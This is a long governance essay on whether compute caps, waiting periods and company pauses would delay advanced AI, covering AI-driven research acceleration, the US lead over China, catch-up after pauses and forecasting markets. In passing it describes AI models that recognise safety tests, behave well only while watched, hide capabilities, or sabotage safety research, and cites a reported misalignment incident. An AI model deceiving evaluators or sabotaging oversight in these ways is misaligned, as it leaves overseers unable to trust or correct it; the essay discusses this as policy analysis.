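Past research gives another reason to doubt that limits on compute would slow progress so much. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically.

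This evidence is more relevant to a limit on the size of individual experiments than to a cap on a company's total capabilities compute. The experiment that works may need only a few chips, but the company may have run hundreds of others that failed. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required doubled each year, so a fixed limit would block more of them over time. Still, if many future improvements need little compute, the true exponent could be below 0.5.

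### Research that is hard to check

AI research may also run into obstacles unrelated to safety rules. *AI Takeoff*, by the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026), modifies the AI Futures Project's model to distinguish two kinds of research judgment. The first is judging which small experiments will also work at full scale. AI systems can learn this fairly easily, because a company eventually runs the large experiment and sees the result. The second is judging whether a better test score reflects real value. This is much harder to learn, because a model can do well on a test without becoming more useful.

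The original model has a single measure of research judgment, which improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. In the modified version, the first kind of judgment still improves at that rate, but the second improves by only 0.5 standard deviations. Without pacing, TED-AI then arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if both kinds improve equally fast.

The 20-month difference is larger than the delay from a 15% cap, so one assumption about how quickly AI systems acquire judgment can matter more than any measure in the table. But nobody has measured the 0.5 figure, so the February 2029 date is better understood as a test of the faster forecast than as an independent forecast.

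This kind of obstacle would also make a waiting period delay AI less, because progress would already be slower. If each new model made research only 5% faster, a 14-day wait would delay AI by less than a day per model.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. He expects people to keep doing the work between well-defined tasks, which is hard to specify and therefore hard to hand over to AI. If he is right, progress will still depend on people even after AI can do every task they can describe.

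### Progress is already about twice as fast

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR investigated for eleven weeks with unusual access to the company's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

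The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. The scores for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration was a measurement error.

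METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the investigators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was able to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

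OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of pretraining results that, according to Larsen and colleagues, also shows remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Doubling the overall rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

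- Capability depends on software and training compute. If only software improves faster, it has to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
- Software research needs both labor and experiments. If they matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't increase, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast.
- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required speedup to perhaps ten times.

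Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times from internal models, which is surprisingly close to the other figure. Both figures are very uncertain, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

If AI does that much of the work, a compute cap should slow research more than it would have a few years ago, because it reduces the labor available as well as the number of experiments. In the earlier illustration, the exponent would approach 1 if AI agents did nearly all the research and the amount they did was proportional to compute. A year's progress would then take up to 4.3 years under the 15% cap. A company could reduce the delay by giving its agents a larger share of the remaining chips, although this would leave less compute for experiments.

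### What is a fixed delay worth when progress speeds up?

Suppose automated AI research is 12 months away at the current pace. If the pace doubles, it is six months away. A measure that delays it by two months would then add a third to the remaining time instead of a sixth. However, the total would be eight months, compared with 14 if progress had not sped up.

In this example, the delay offsets only two of the six months lost to acceleration. At 1.3 times the old pace, the low end of METR's range, the loss is just under three months, and the roughly two-month delay from a 60- to 90-day waiting period would offset most of it. At three times the old pace, the loss is eight months, so only a measure as strong as the compute cap would offset it.

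The value of a delay depends on how much people can get done in it. Legislatures and diplomats don't work faster just because AI research speeds up, so a two-month delay gives them only two months of work at their usual pace. Alignment researchers can use AI too, but much of their work is hard to check, so AI may speed it up less. Suppose AI makes capabilities research twice as fast, so that a milestone 12 months away arrives in six, but makes alignment research only 1.5 times as fast. Before the milestone, alignment researchers would do work that used to take nine months, instead of the 12 months of work they would have done without the speedup. A two-month delay would add three months' worth of work, just enough to make up the difference.

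Lifland published his estimates four weeks after METR's report, so they presumably already take the acceleration into account and don't need to be halved or doubled again. But if progress speeds up further, a waiting period measured in days will restrict companies more, because each model will become outdated sooner. A cap measured as a percentage of compute doesn't become stricter in this way.

### Caps or safety tests?

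Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want to slow frontier AI development. Amodei would use capability thresholds tied to safety to trigger the slowdown, while the AI Futures Project would limit capabilities compute now, regardless of test results. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls these approaches conditional and unconditional pacing.

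Conditional pacing is attractive because it delays AI only when there is a reason to. A cap slows a company with excellent safety practices as much as a careless one, and the company can't shorten the delay by doing better alignment work. Under a good conditional rule, safety research would be the fastest way to get a model approved. Lifland and colleagues accepted much of this argument in August. They noted that under a limit on risk, companies would have reason to agree on safer algorithms even if those were ten times less efficient. Companies could also advance when it was safe, which would give them more capable AI to use for safety research.

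The main objection is that nobody can measure the risk well enough yet. A company would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that its model is safe, and experts could easily disagree about whether to accept it. Lifland still thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, because he trusts the companies' own judgment even less. But he thinks disputes over these decisions are unavoidable, and his group now argues that safety cases are not currently the right basis for pacing.

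The dispute depends largely on how often tests detect dangerous models. Suppose a failed test leads to a six-month pause, and testers wrongly fail 10% of safe models. If they catch 80% of dangerous models, the rule works well, delaying dangerous models by an average of 4.8 months and safe ones by 0.6 months. If they catch only 20% because dangerous models recognize the tests, the average delay for dangerous models falls to 1.2 months, and a cap would be better even though it also slows safe models.

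There is little real experience to draw on. The rule that delayed parts of OpenAI's work on Astra for several weeks was conditional, but it depended on a test of the model's capabilities. Testing whether a model is aligned is harder, because the model may behave well only while people are watching.

A conditional rule may also stop the wrong activity. If a failed test blocks only a training run, researchers can keep improving the software, as they can when pretraining is postponed. Lifland therefore wants any pacing rule to slow software progress too. Otherwise, rivals could steal the unused improvements, and the company could catch up quickly after the restriction ended.

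Pachocki's own proposal combines the two approaches. Developers would agree on limits that they would not cross until people could better understand and monitor AI behavior. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable pretrained model, so developers would not go below a certain level. The delay would have no fixed length, because it would end only when monitoring reached a specific milestone.

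Larsen and colleagues support the proposal but consider it weaker than other ways of pacing, because it doesn't restrict progress in later stages of training and a company could manipulate the measurement. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but a change in the training data or in how the model divides up text could be much harder to judge. Larsen and colleagues still think a specific number is harder to manipulate than a safety case.

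Researchers also disagree about where to apply the restriction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, would rather block the internal use of dangerous models than reallocate compute. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, finds the two approaches about equally good, with a slight preference for compute caps. A cap slows research immediately, while a restriction on internal use has more of its effect later, when new models speed up research more. A long enough restriction on internal use would also delay when an AI system could sabotage safety research or train its successor to share its goals. Leaving politics aside, Lifland and Dean would combine the two, but they would support whichever one was clearly more feasible.

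Restricting internal use would still require governments to audit compute, which is difficult. Inspectors would have to check that a company was not running a forbidden model on hidden chips, and that its researchers were not using a competitor's newest model instead.

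## How much of a delay is lost to rivals and catch-up?

If the leading AI company pauses while its rivals continue, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by no more than the company's lead. In November 2026 the best US company was about two or three months ahead of the next, and the United States was roughly three to eight months ahead of China. A year-long pause by the leading company alone would therefore cause a delay of a few months at most. If every US company paused for a year, the delay might be three to eight months, or longer if Chinese developers depend on American models. Unusually fast progress after the pause could cancel part of the delay.

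### Leads between US companies

In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as a model Anthropic had released six weeks earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 then raised the record to 174, according to the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

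The top score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 174 in November 2026, or about 1.6 points per month. At that pace, Anthropic's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra was worth about three months. At the faster pace since June 2026, it was worth about two. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which may have shortened the lead again. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped that month, Google would have needed three to five months to close its eight-point gap.

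These leads rarely last. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year from March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest run, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A company can stay ahead longer than any one of its models by releasing a better one, but it can't do that during a pause.

### The American lead over China

The usual way to measure a country's lag is to find when a foreign model first reached the score of the country's best model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. The lag grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, so by December 3 it was 93 days.

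The estimated gap between Chinese and US models can change by several months depending on the tests used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an earlier model, was less than two months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis but about five months behind on Epoch's. scaling01 prefers Epoch's index because the other gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems and doesn't account for how hard each test is.

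Government testers have found longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests how well models can break into computer networks, reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot's autumn model did about as well as an Anthropic model from June. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch's hacking scores and found a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

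| Chinese model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | CAISI's overall score | About 8 |
| Kimi K3, July | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3, July | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3, October | Epoch's hacking score | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, autumn | AISI's hacking tests | About 4 to 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | About 3 |

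All of these estimates describe the past, but a pause is limited by how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which is harder to estimate. In July, scaling01 forecast that Moonshot would match Claude Mythos Preview in late December, 8.6 months after Anthropic gave that model to selected organizations. Moonshot seems to have taken only six to seven months. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October and beat Claude Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview, on the index that Raschka used. However, that index may overstate the capabilities of Chinese models, as its sister index does.

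### What public scores miss

Comparisons of public releases probably understate the American lead, because companies use their best models before they sell them. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, but the public got a comparable model only on June 9, so such a comparison would date that capability 15 weeks too late. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks American companies test theirs for longer, which could add about a month to the gap.

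A safety delay can look like Chinese progress. If a US company finishes a model and then holds it back, the gap between the countries' public models narrows even though neither country's technology has changed. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an assumed US lead of 6 to 12 months might have disappeared. But scaling01 believed US companies were holding back stronger models at the time.

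Developers can also train for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, with the best closed ones. The open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz thought that the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use, and guessed that it was six months behind overall. Overall, the evidence fits an American lead of five to eight months better than the three months that public scores suggest.

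A US government that ordered a pause would probably not want to use up its whole lead over China. Carlsmith worries that a slowdown could give authoritarian states an advantage, and thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this. If officials insisted on staying two months ahead, a six-month lead would allow a pause of only four months.

### Would an American slowdown also slow China?

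Lifland and colleagues think Chinese progress would slow during an American pause, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Suppose China is six months behind, a dangerous capability is six months beyond today's best American model, and every US company pauses. Chinese developers can still learn from existing American models, so they draw level after six months. After that, they have nobody to copy. If they keep up their old speed, they reach the dangerous capability in month 12, six months later than the Americans would have without a pause. If they manage only half that speed, they reach it in month 18, so an American pause of up to 12 months would delay the capability by the full length of the pause.

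The benefit shrinks if the dangerous capability is close. If it is only one month beyond today's best American model, Chinese developers working at half speed would reach it in month 8, and the longest useful pause would be seven months instead of twelve.

There is good evidence that Chinese developers learn from American models, but no good evidence of how much they depend on them. Anthropic has repeatedly traced attempts at distillation (training a new model on a stronger one's outputs) to Chinese companies. scaling01 also found that Chinese developers' scores had risen faster than American developers' since about autumn 2025, even though the Chinese developers had fewer chips. That would make sense if following is easier than leading, but it could also reflect luck, training aimed at popular tests, or the choice to look at China's two fastest-improving companies.

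Some Chinese achievements are hard to explain by copying. Kimi K3 beat every American model in a web design comparison, and it matched the best of them at writing efficient code for AI chips, which speeds up research. Chinese companies can also learn from each other. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) notes that most of them publish their models' weights and code, and describes a loop in which wide adoption leads to further improvements. An American pause would probably slow China somewhat, but it may be too optimistic to expect China to slow to half speed.

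Over a long pause, better algorithms would let even a rival with far less compute catch up. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months per halving, so the first rival could take anywhere from about one and a half to four years. Algorithms might also improve more slowly during a pause, or faster if AI systems did the research.

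### What chip controls add to the lead

US export controls are meant to widen the lead by limiting China's access to advanced chips. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, that sevenfold disadvantage would by itself put China almost two years behind. The actual gap is well under a year, possibly because Chinese companies are copying, using their chips more efficiently or renting chips abroad.

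The AI researcher Nathan Lambert was surprised that the top closed models had not pulled further ahead of open ones even though they had more compute, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. Luong also found Chinese developers close to the frontier despite their shortage of chips. By contrast, Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that the shortage slows each round of experiments, and that the American lead in coding agents is large and doesn't appear to be shrinking.

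Chip controls could matter more as AI systems do more of the research. A Chinese company might build a model as good as an American one but have only enough chips to run a fraction as many copies. The controls would then limit how many AI researchers it could run, as well as how many experiments. They would also make an American pause more useful, because Chinese developers would advance more slowly after catching up.

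### When progress catches up after a pause

A delay shrinks because of rivals, and also because developers can catch up after a halt by using the chips, ideas and customer data that built up during it.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for catch-up to cancel a delay. First, the restriction has to end suddenly or companies have to evade it. Second, developers have to be able to get back to where they would have been. Stored-up chips make no difference if the restriction stays in force, and a government can prevent a sudden jump by raising the limit gradually. But a sudden end is quite possible, because a law could expire, a court could strike it down, or a government could abandon it after a foreign breakthrough.

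How much developers can catch up after a pause is less clear. They could return to where they would have been as soon as the pause ends, or resume at the old speed and stay behind by the full length of the pause. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between these extremes but doesn't know where. Full catch-up is unlikely because developers learn from each training run, so a very large run goes better if the company has already done one a tenth the size. A paused company also misses the revenue and better research tools that newer models would have brought.

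In this example, developers pause for 12 months, then progress at 1.5 times or twice the normal speed until they catch up to where they would have been without the pause. D is how many months of normal progress away the dangerous capability was when the pause began.

net delay = 12 − D × (1 − 1 ÷ catch-up speed)

| Distance to the dangerous capability | Net delay at 1.5 times normal speed | Net delay at twice normal speed |
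|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 months | 9 months |
| 24 months | 4 months | None |

If developers work at double speed after a pause, they can make up all the lost time before reaching a danger that was two years away at normal speed, but only three months of it if the danger was six months away.

When the pause ends, a company could plausibly do research twice as fast as before, at least at first. The computing power that the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. A company whose chips grew that fast would end the pause with 2.5 times as many, and if research speed varies with compute to the power of 0.75, its research would be about twice as fast. The advantage would fade as the company used up the easier ideas, so some of the delay from the pause in the bottom row would probably remain.

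Catch-up can also be dangerous in itself. Steady progress over two years gives researchers and governments time to study each new level of capability. If progress instead stops for two years and then suddenly jumps to the same point, they have almost no time to study the most dangerous levels. Limiting the number of chips avoids much of this problem, because no unused stock of chips builds up.

A company that can catch up quickly after a pause may regain its place, so it has less to fear from pausing than a company that can only resume at its old speed and would lose its lead for good.

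### Is it better to wait?

The example favors pausing late, when little time remains to make up lost ground. AI Impacts adds that near the end, researchers can study more powerful models and have a clearer idea of what dangerous ones look like. Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 on similar grounds. AI systems should also be able to do more of the safety research by then, so a month's pause would produce more of it. And a company that uses up a three-month lead now and can't regain it won't have it when the danger is greater.

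The reply is that nobody can know when that moment will come. Governments see the best models late, and a model may hide what it can do. If AI speeds up AI research, developers could also pass through the most dangerous stage in a few weeks, before anyone agreed that it had begun.

The strength of this reply depends on who has to act. Suppose a month's pause just before the dangerous capability arrives is worth four times as much as a month's pause now. Waiting is then better only if the chance of pausing at the right moment is above 25%. A company that can stop a training run the same day might reasonably expect its chance to be higher than that. A legislature that needs a year to pass a law probably can't, so it has more reason to act early, even if the best time for a company to pause is late.

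Lawmakers can also pass a rule early and have it take effect later. Carlsmith calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes". He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged, and prefers restrictions that apply again at each new level of capability. These don't require anyone to predict the most dangerous month, but someone still has to recognize when a model has reached the next level.

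## What do explicit forecasts say, and how have earlier ones done?

A panel of professional forecasters gives a 19% chance that deliberate pacing will delay very capable AI by a year or more. This is the most direct forecast of delay so far. There are almost no forecasts of the share of resources going to safety. Earlier predictions were wrong in both directions. Traders thought a company was unlikely to pause less than two months before OpenAI did, and they later expected Anthropic to stop training sooner than it did.

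### A forecast of the delay itself

Macroscopic Ventures, a funder, commissioned the panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organization, and the panel's results came out in December 2026. Eight forecasters estimated how likely pacing was to delay TED-AI (AI that can do nearly all white-collar work) by at least 1, 6, 12 and 24 months. They answered once for pacing required by the US government and once for any deliberate pacing, including voluntary steps by companies.

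In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar puts the median delay from pacing of any kind at about four months and the mean at about eight. The mean is about twice the median because a small chance of a very long delay pulls it up. The mean also depends on how long the longest delays would last, which can't be determined from questions that stop at 24 months.

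The forecasters disagreed most about long delays. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would extend to two years ranged from 17% to 80%. Multiplying these by the pooled 19% chance of a one-year delay gives a 3% to 15% chance of a delay of two years or more.

The forecasters also disagreed about whether US government pacing would cause at least a month's delay. Four put the chance at 25% to 30%, and the other four put it at 55% to 70%. Voluntary measures are more likely to cause a delay that long, since some of the forecasters thought companies might already have caused one.

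### Dates that assume nobody slows down

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. These dates are conditional on that assumption, whereas unconditional dates would also account for the chance that people slow down.

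Suppose AI will reach some capability in December 2027 if nobody slows down, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that delays it to December 2029. The average arrival date is about May 2028, although the capability has no chance of arriving that month. Two people who share these beliefs might therefore give different forecasts, with one answering "December 2027", conditional on no slowdown, and the other "May 2028", the unconditional average.

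Oscar added the panel's delays to the AI Futures Project's no-slowdown forecasts, and the median date for TED-AI moved back by seven to nine months. This is more than the panel's median delay of four months because, when the arrival date is very uncertain, adding a delay moves the median date by roughly the mean delay rather than the median delay.

This calculation treats pacing as equally likely whether AI arrives soon or late. But the panelists who doubted that the government would act tended to be those who expected TED-AI soonest. If they are right, slowdowns will mostly happen if AI would have arrived late anyway, so the earliest dates should move less than Oscar's adjustment implies.

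Risk is also harder to estimate because more dangerous systems produce more warning signs, which make a slowdown more likely. If nobody slows down, the danger may have been too small to alarm anyone, so a world without a slowdown is probably a little less dangerous than it sounds.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the scenario's authors gave a 5% to 20% chance to Plan A "or something like it". The top of that range is about the same chance that the Swift panel gives a one-year delay, and Plan A's slowdown lasts a decade, so the authors may be more hopeful about governments than the panel is. They recommend a much stronger response than they expect. On December 1, Lifland wrote that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

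Other writers handle slowdowns differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and adds that collective action to limit progress would lengthen his timelines. Scott Alexander's dates for wide adoption already account for regulation. He notes on Astral Codex Ten that regulation has delayed even the self-driving car company Waymo by only about five years.

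Metaculus, a website that pools its users' probabilities, asked when AI would be able to develop AI software, both if the US restricted compute before 2026 and if it did not. The estimates were July 2028 with restrictions and April 2027 without them, a difference of 15 months. Only 12 people took part. The US imposed no restrictions, so Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed them, and nobody can check the difference.

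Even perfect conditional forecasts would not show how much delay the restrictions cause, because a government would be more likely to restrict compute if AI were advancing quickly, and fast progress would bring the date forward. The 15-month difference could therefore be smaller than the delay the restrictions cause.

### Treaties and legal limits

Most public forecasts about governments cover whether they will reach an agreement or pass a rule, not how much delay would follow. Some come from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Several of the questions mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

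| Question | Source and date | Forecasters | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 144 | 9% |
| US and China sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 110 | 5% |
| International moratorium on frontier AGI development before 2034 | Manifold, March 2026 | About 9 | 23% |
| US government controls any US AI company or project before 2029 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 111 | 23% |
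| US restricts compute capacity before 2050 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 106 | 40% |

These figures all predate the attack on Hugging Face, so they could be higher now. The moratorium market has strict conditions, including serious enforcement, yet its price is well above the Metaculus figures for a US-China deal. This may be partly because the market has at least four more years to run, but it has about nine traders, so the price may also reflect the views of one or two optimists.

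Small changes in a question's wording can affect forecasts as much as real events do. In January 2025, 19 forecasters gave a 35% chance on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* that the US and China would sign such a treaty before 2030. That July, forecasters gave a 19% chance on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024). Becoming a party usually means ratifying a treaty as well as signing it, and US ratification requires two thirds of the Senate. The gap may also reflect different forecasters or the six months between the forecasts.

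"Controls or monitors" is also much weaker than "limits". A treaty that only required the two countries to exchange data on large training runs might count, though it wouldn't cause any delay. They have not yet agreed even to that. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round planned for November.

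Some forecasters doubt that even a catastrophe would prompt an adequate policy response. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* listed a question on whether the response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. The 34 forecasters put the chance at 78%.

### Almost nobody forecasts the safety share

There are almost no forecasts of safety spending and staffing. The closest question on Metaculus has the short title "Leading Lab No Safety", and its 41 forecasters gave 28% for 2030. The title suggests a yes-or-no question about whether a leading company neglects safety, so the answer would not show whether a company with a safety team gives it 2% or 20% of its compute.

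One reason for the gap is that forecasting sites need a published number to decide who was right, and they had little to use before Anthropic published its estimate in September 2026. Forecasters could now predict whether Anthropic will report more than 10% for some week in 2027, though the company would decide what counts as safety.

### The record on company pauses

In March 2024, Metaculus opened *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing*, a question on whether any of the three companies would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. A pause of any length would count. The forecast was 5% in October 2024, with 82 forecasters, and fell to 2.5% by mid-2025 and 0.1% by October 2025. No company announced such a pause before the deadline, as the forecasters had thought likely.

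Traders on Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* were less accurate. In May 2025 they put the chance of an announcement at 12%, even though their market would resolve the same way as the Metaculus question. Manifold uses play money, so traders gain little by correcting an overpriced long shot.

Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, offered a contract on whether OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or xAI would pause any AI research, training or development for safety reasons before 2027. On June 3, 2026, the price implied a 10% chance, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026). Despite the low odds, OpenAI paused some of its training in late July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused aspects of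 AI development in response to safety concerns.

A single surprise doesn't prove that the 10% price was wrong. But the pause was five times as likely to happen if the true chance was 50%, which is fair evidence that traders were too skeptical. They had bet only about $5,000 in total, $4 of it in the previous day, so few people had much reason to correct the price.

The rules in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* bar employees of the companies, and anyone else with inside information, from trading. This keeps the market fair to other traders but makes it a poor early warning of a pause. OpenAI's pause began about three weeks before the company disclosed it, and people who knew about it during that time were not allowed to trade.

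After OpenAI's second pause, traders may have overcorrected. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported that on October 10, Polymarket, another real-money market, gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, so the traders were roughly right about what the company would do but expected it too early.

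### The record on governments and the public

At a 2023 workshop organized by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, five or six people forecast each question. They gave a 15% chance that the US would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden's short-lived executive order introduced this requirement later in 2023. They also gave a 15% chance of restrictions on compute capacity by 2027, and none were in force by early December 2026. The forecasters underestimated how quickly a government could require reporting, but they were right to doubt that it would soon restrict compute.

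Matthew Barnett predicted in November 2023 that regulation would become stricter and broader. This has come partly true, as there are more binding rules now, but no US law limits the pace of development. Fox predicted in 2025 that there would be a major public wake-up within one to three years. That prediction looks more accurate so far, though it fits AI companies' staff and executives better than voters.

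Forecasters have also misjudged how companies behave when they expect scrutiny. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests two reasons: some respondents did not extend the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that made their models look dangerous, but the companies did report them.

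### What happened to AI 2027?

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, splits into two endings in October 2027, after a leaked memo reveals that the leading company's most capable system is probably misaligned. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending, they keep using it, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, they restrict the system and replace it with models whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence still arrives in 2028, so the slowdown lasts months rather than years.

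It is too early to judge which ending is more accurate, because neither is due yet. The authors found the race ending most plausible and wrote the slowdown ending as a way people might keep control, so the slowdown should not be counted as their prediction.

*AI 2027* seems to have underestimated how early companies would respond. In 2026, the public saw a serious case of misalignment in the attack on Hugging Face, more than a year before the fictional leak. OpenAI and Anthropic then voluntarily held back some training, whereas in the scenario no company pauses training for safety before the committee meets. But the response has been much weaker than in the scenario's slowdown ending, where the US government uses its powers to combine rival companies' compute.

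*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) scored the scenario's technical predictions more precisely. It found in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. Using METR's subsequent report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their own model.

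### Why the response is hard to forecast

Until July 2026, no frontier company had announced a pause in training for safety reasons, so forecasters had almost nothing to extrapolate from. A standard rule for such cases, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary year with a pause and one without to the years observed so far. If you start counting in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, there were three years without a pause, and the rule gives a 20% chance of one in 2026. If you start in 2016, OpenAI's first full year, it gives 8%. Counting the 2026 pause, the rule gives 33% for 2027 with the 2023 start and 15% with the 2016 start. All four estimates leave out how much more dangerous the models have become.

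Forecasts of delay are also hard to score. If TED-AI arrives in 2029, the Swift panelists could still argue about whether pacing delayed it by a year, because estimates of when it would have arrived without a slowdown are unstable. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than his co-authors did, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November the whole group expected one in 2027. That shift of at least a year is larger than the panel's mean delay of eight months.

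Questions about company behavior are easier to check, but their terms can be so loose that the answers mean little. The full terms of Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* cover a pause in developing any model "or any other AI research, for safety reasons", and they set no minimum length. The contract might therefore pay as much if one company stopped one experiment for an afternoon to fix a security flaw as it would if every company stopped for ten years.

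Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* has a higher bar, but it can be unclear which companies qualify. The question stood at 25% in May 2026, with about three traders. It counts only companies with a market capitalization above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. Anthropic had no market capitalization in the usual sense until its shares began trading in November, 11 days before it announced its delay. If it had made the same announcement in October, whether that counted could have depended on how someone read the definition.

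Other forecasting questions require judgment to resolve. In October 2025, 47 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 22% chance that the chief executive of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet would publicly commit to specific limits on the autonomy of the company's AI systems before 2027. Sam Altman has since proposed limits on superintelligence, which might count as a commitment on a generous reading but not on a strict one.

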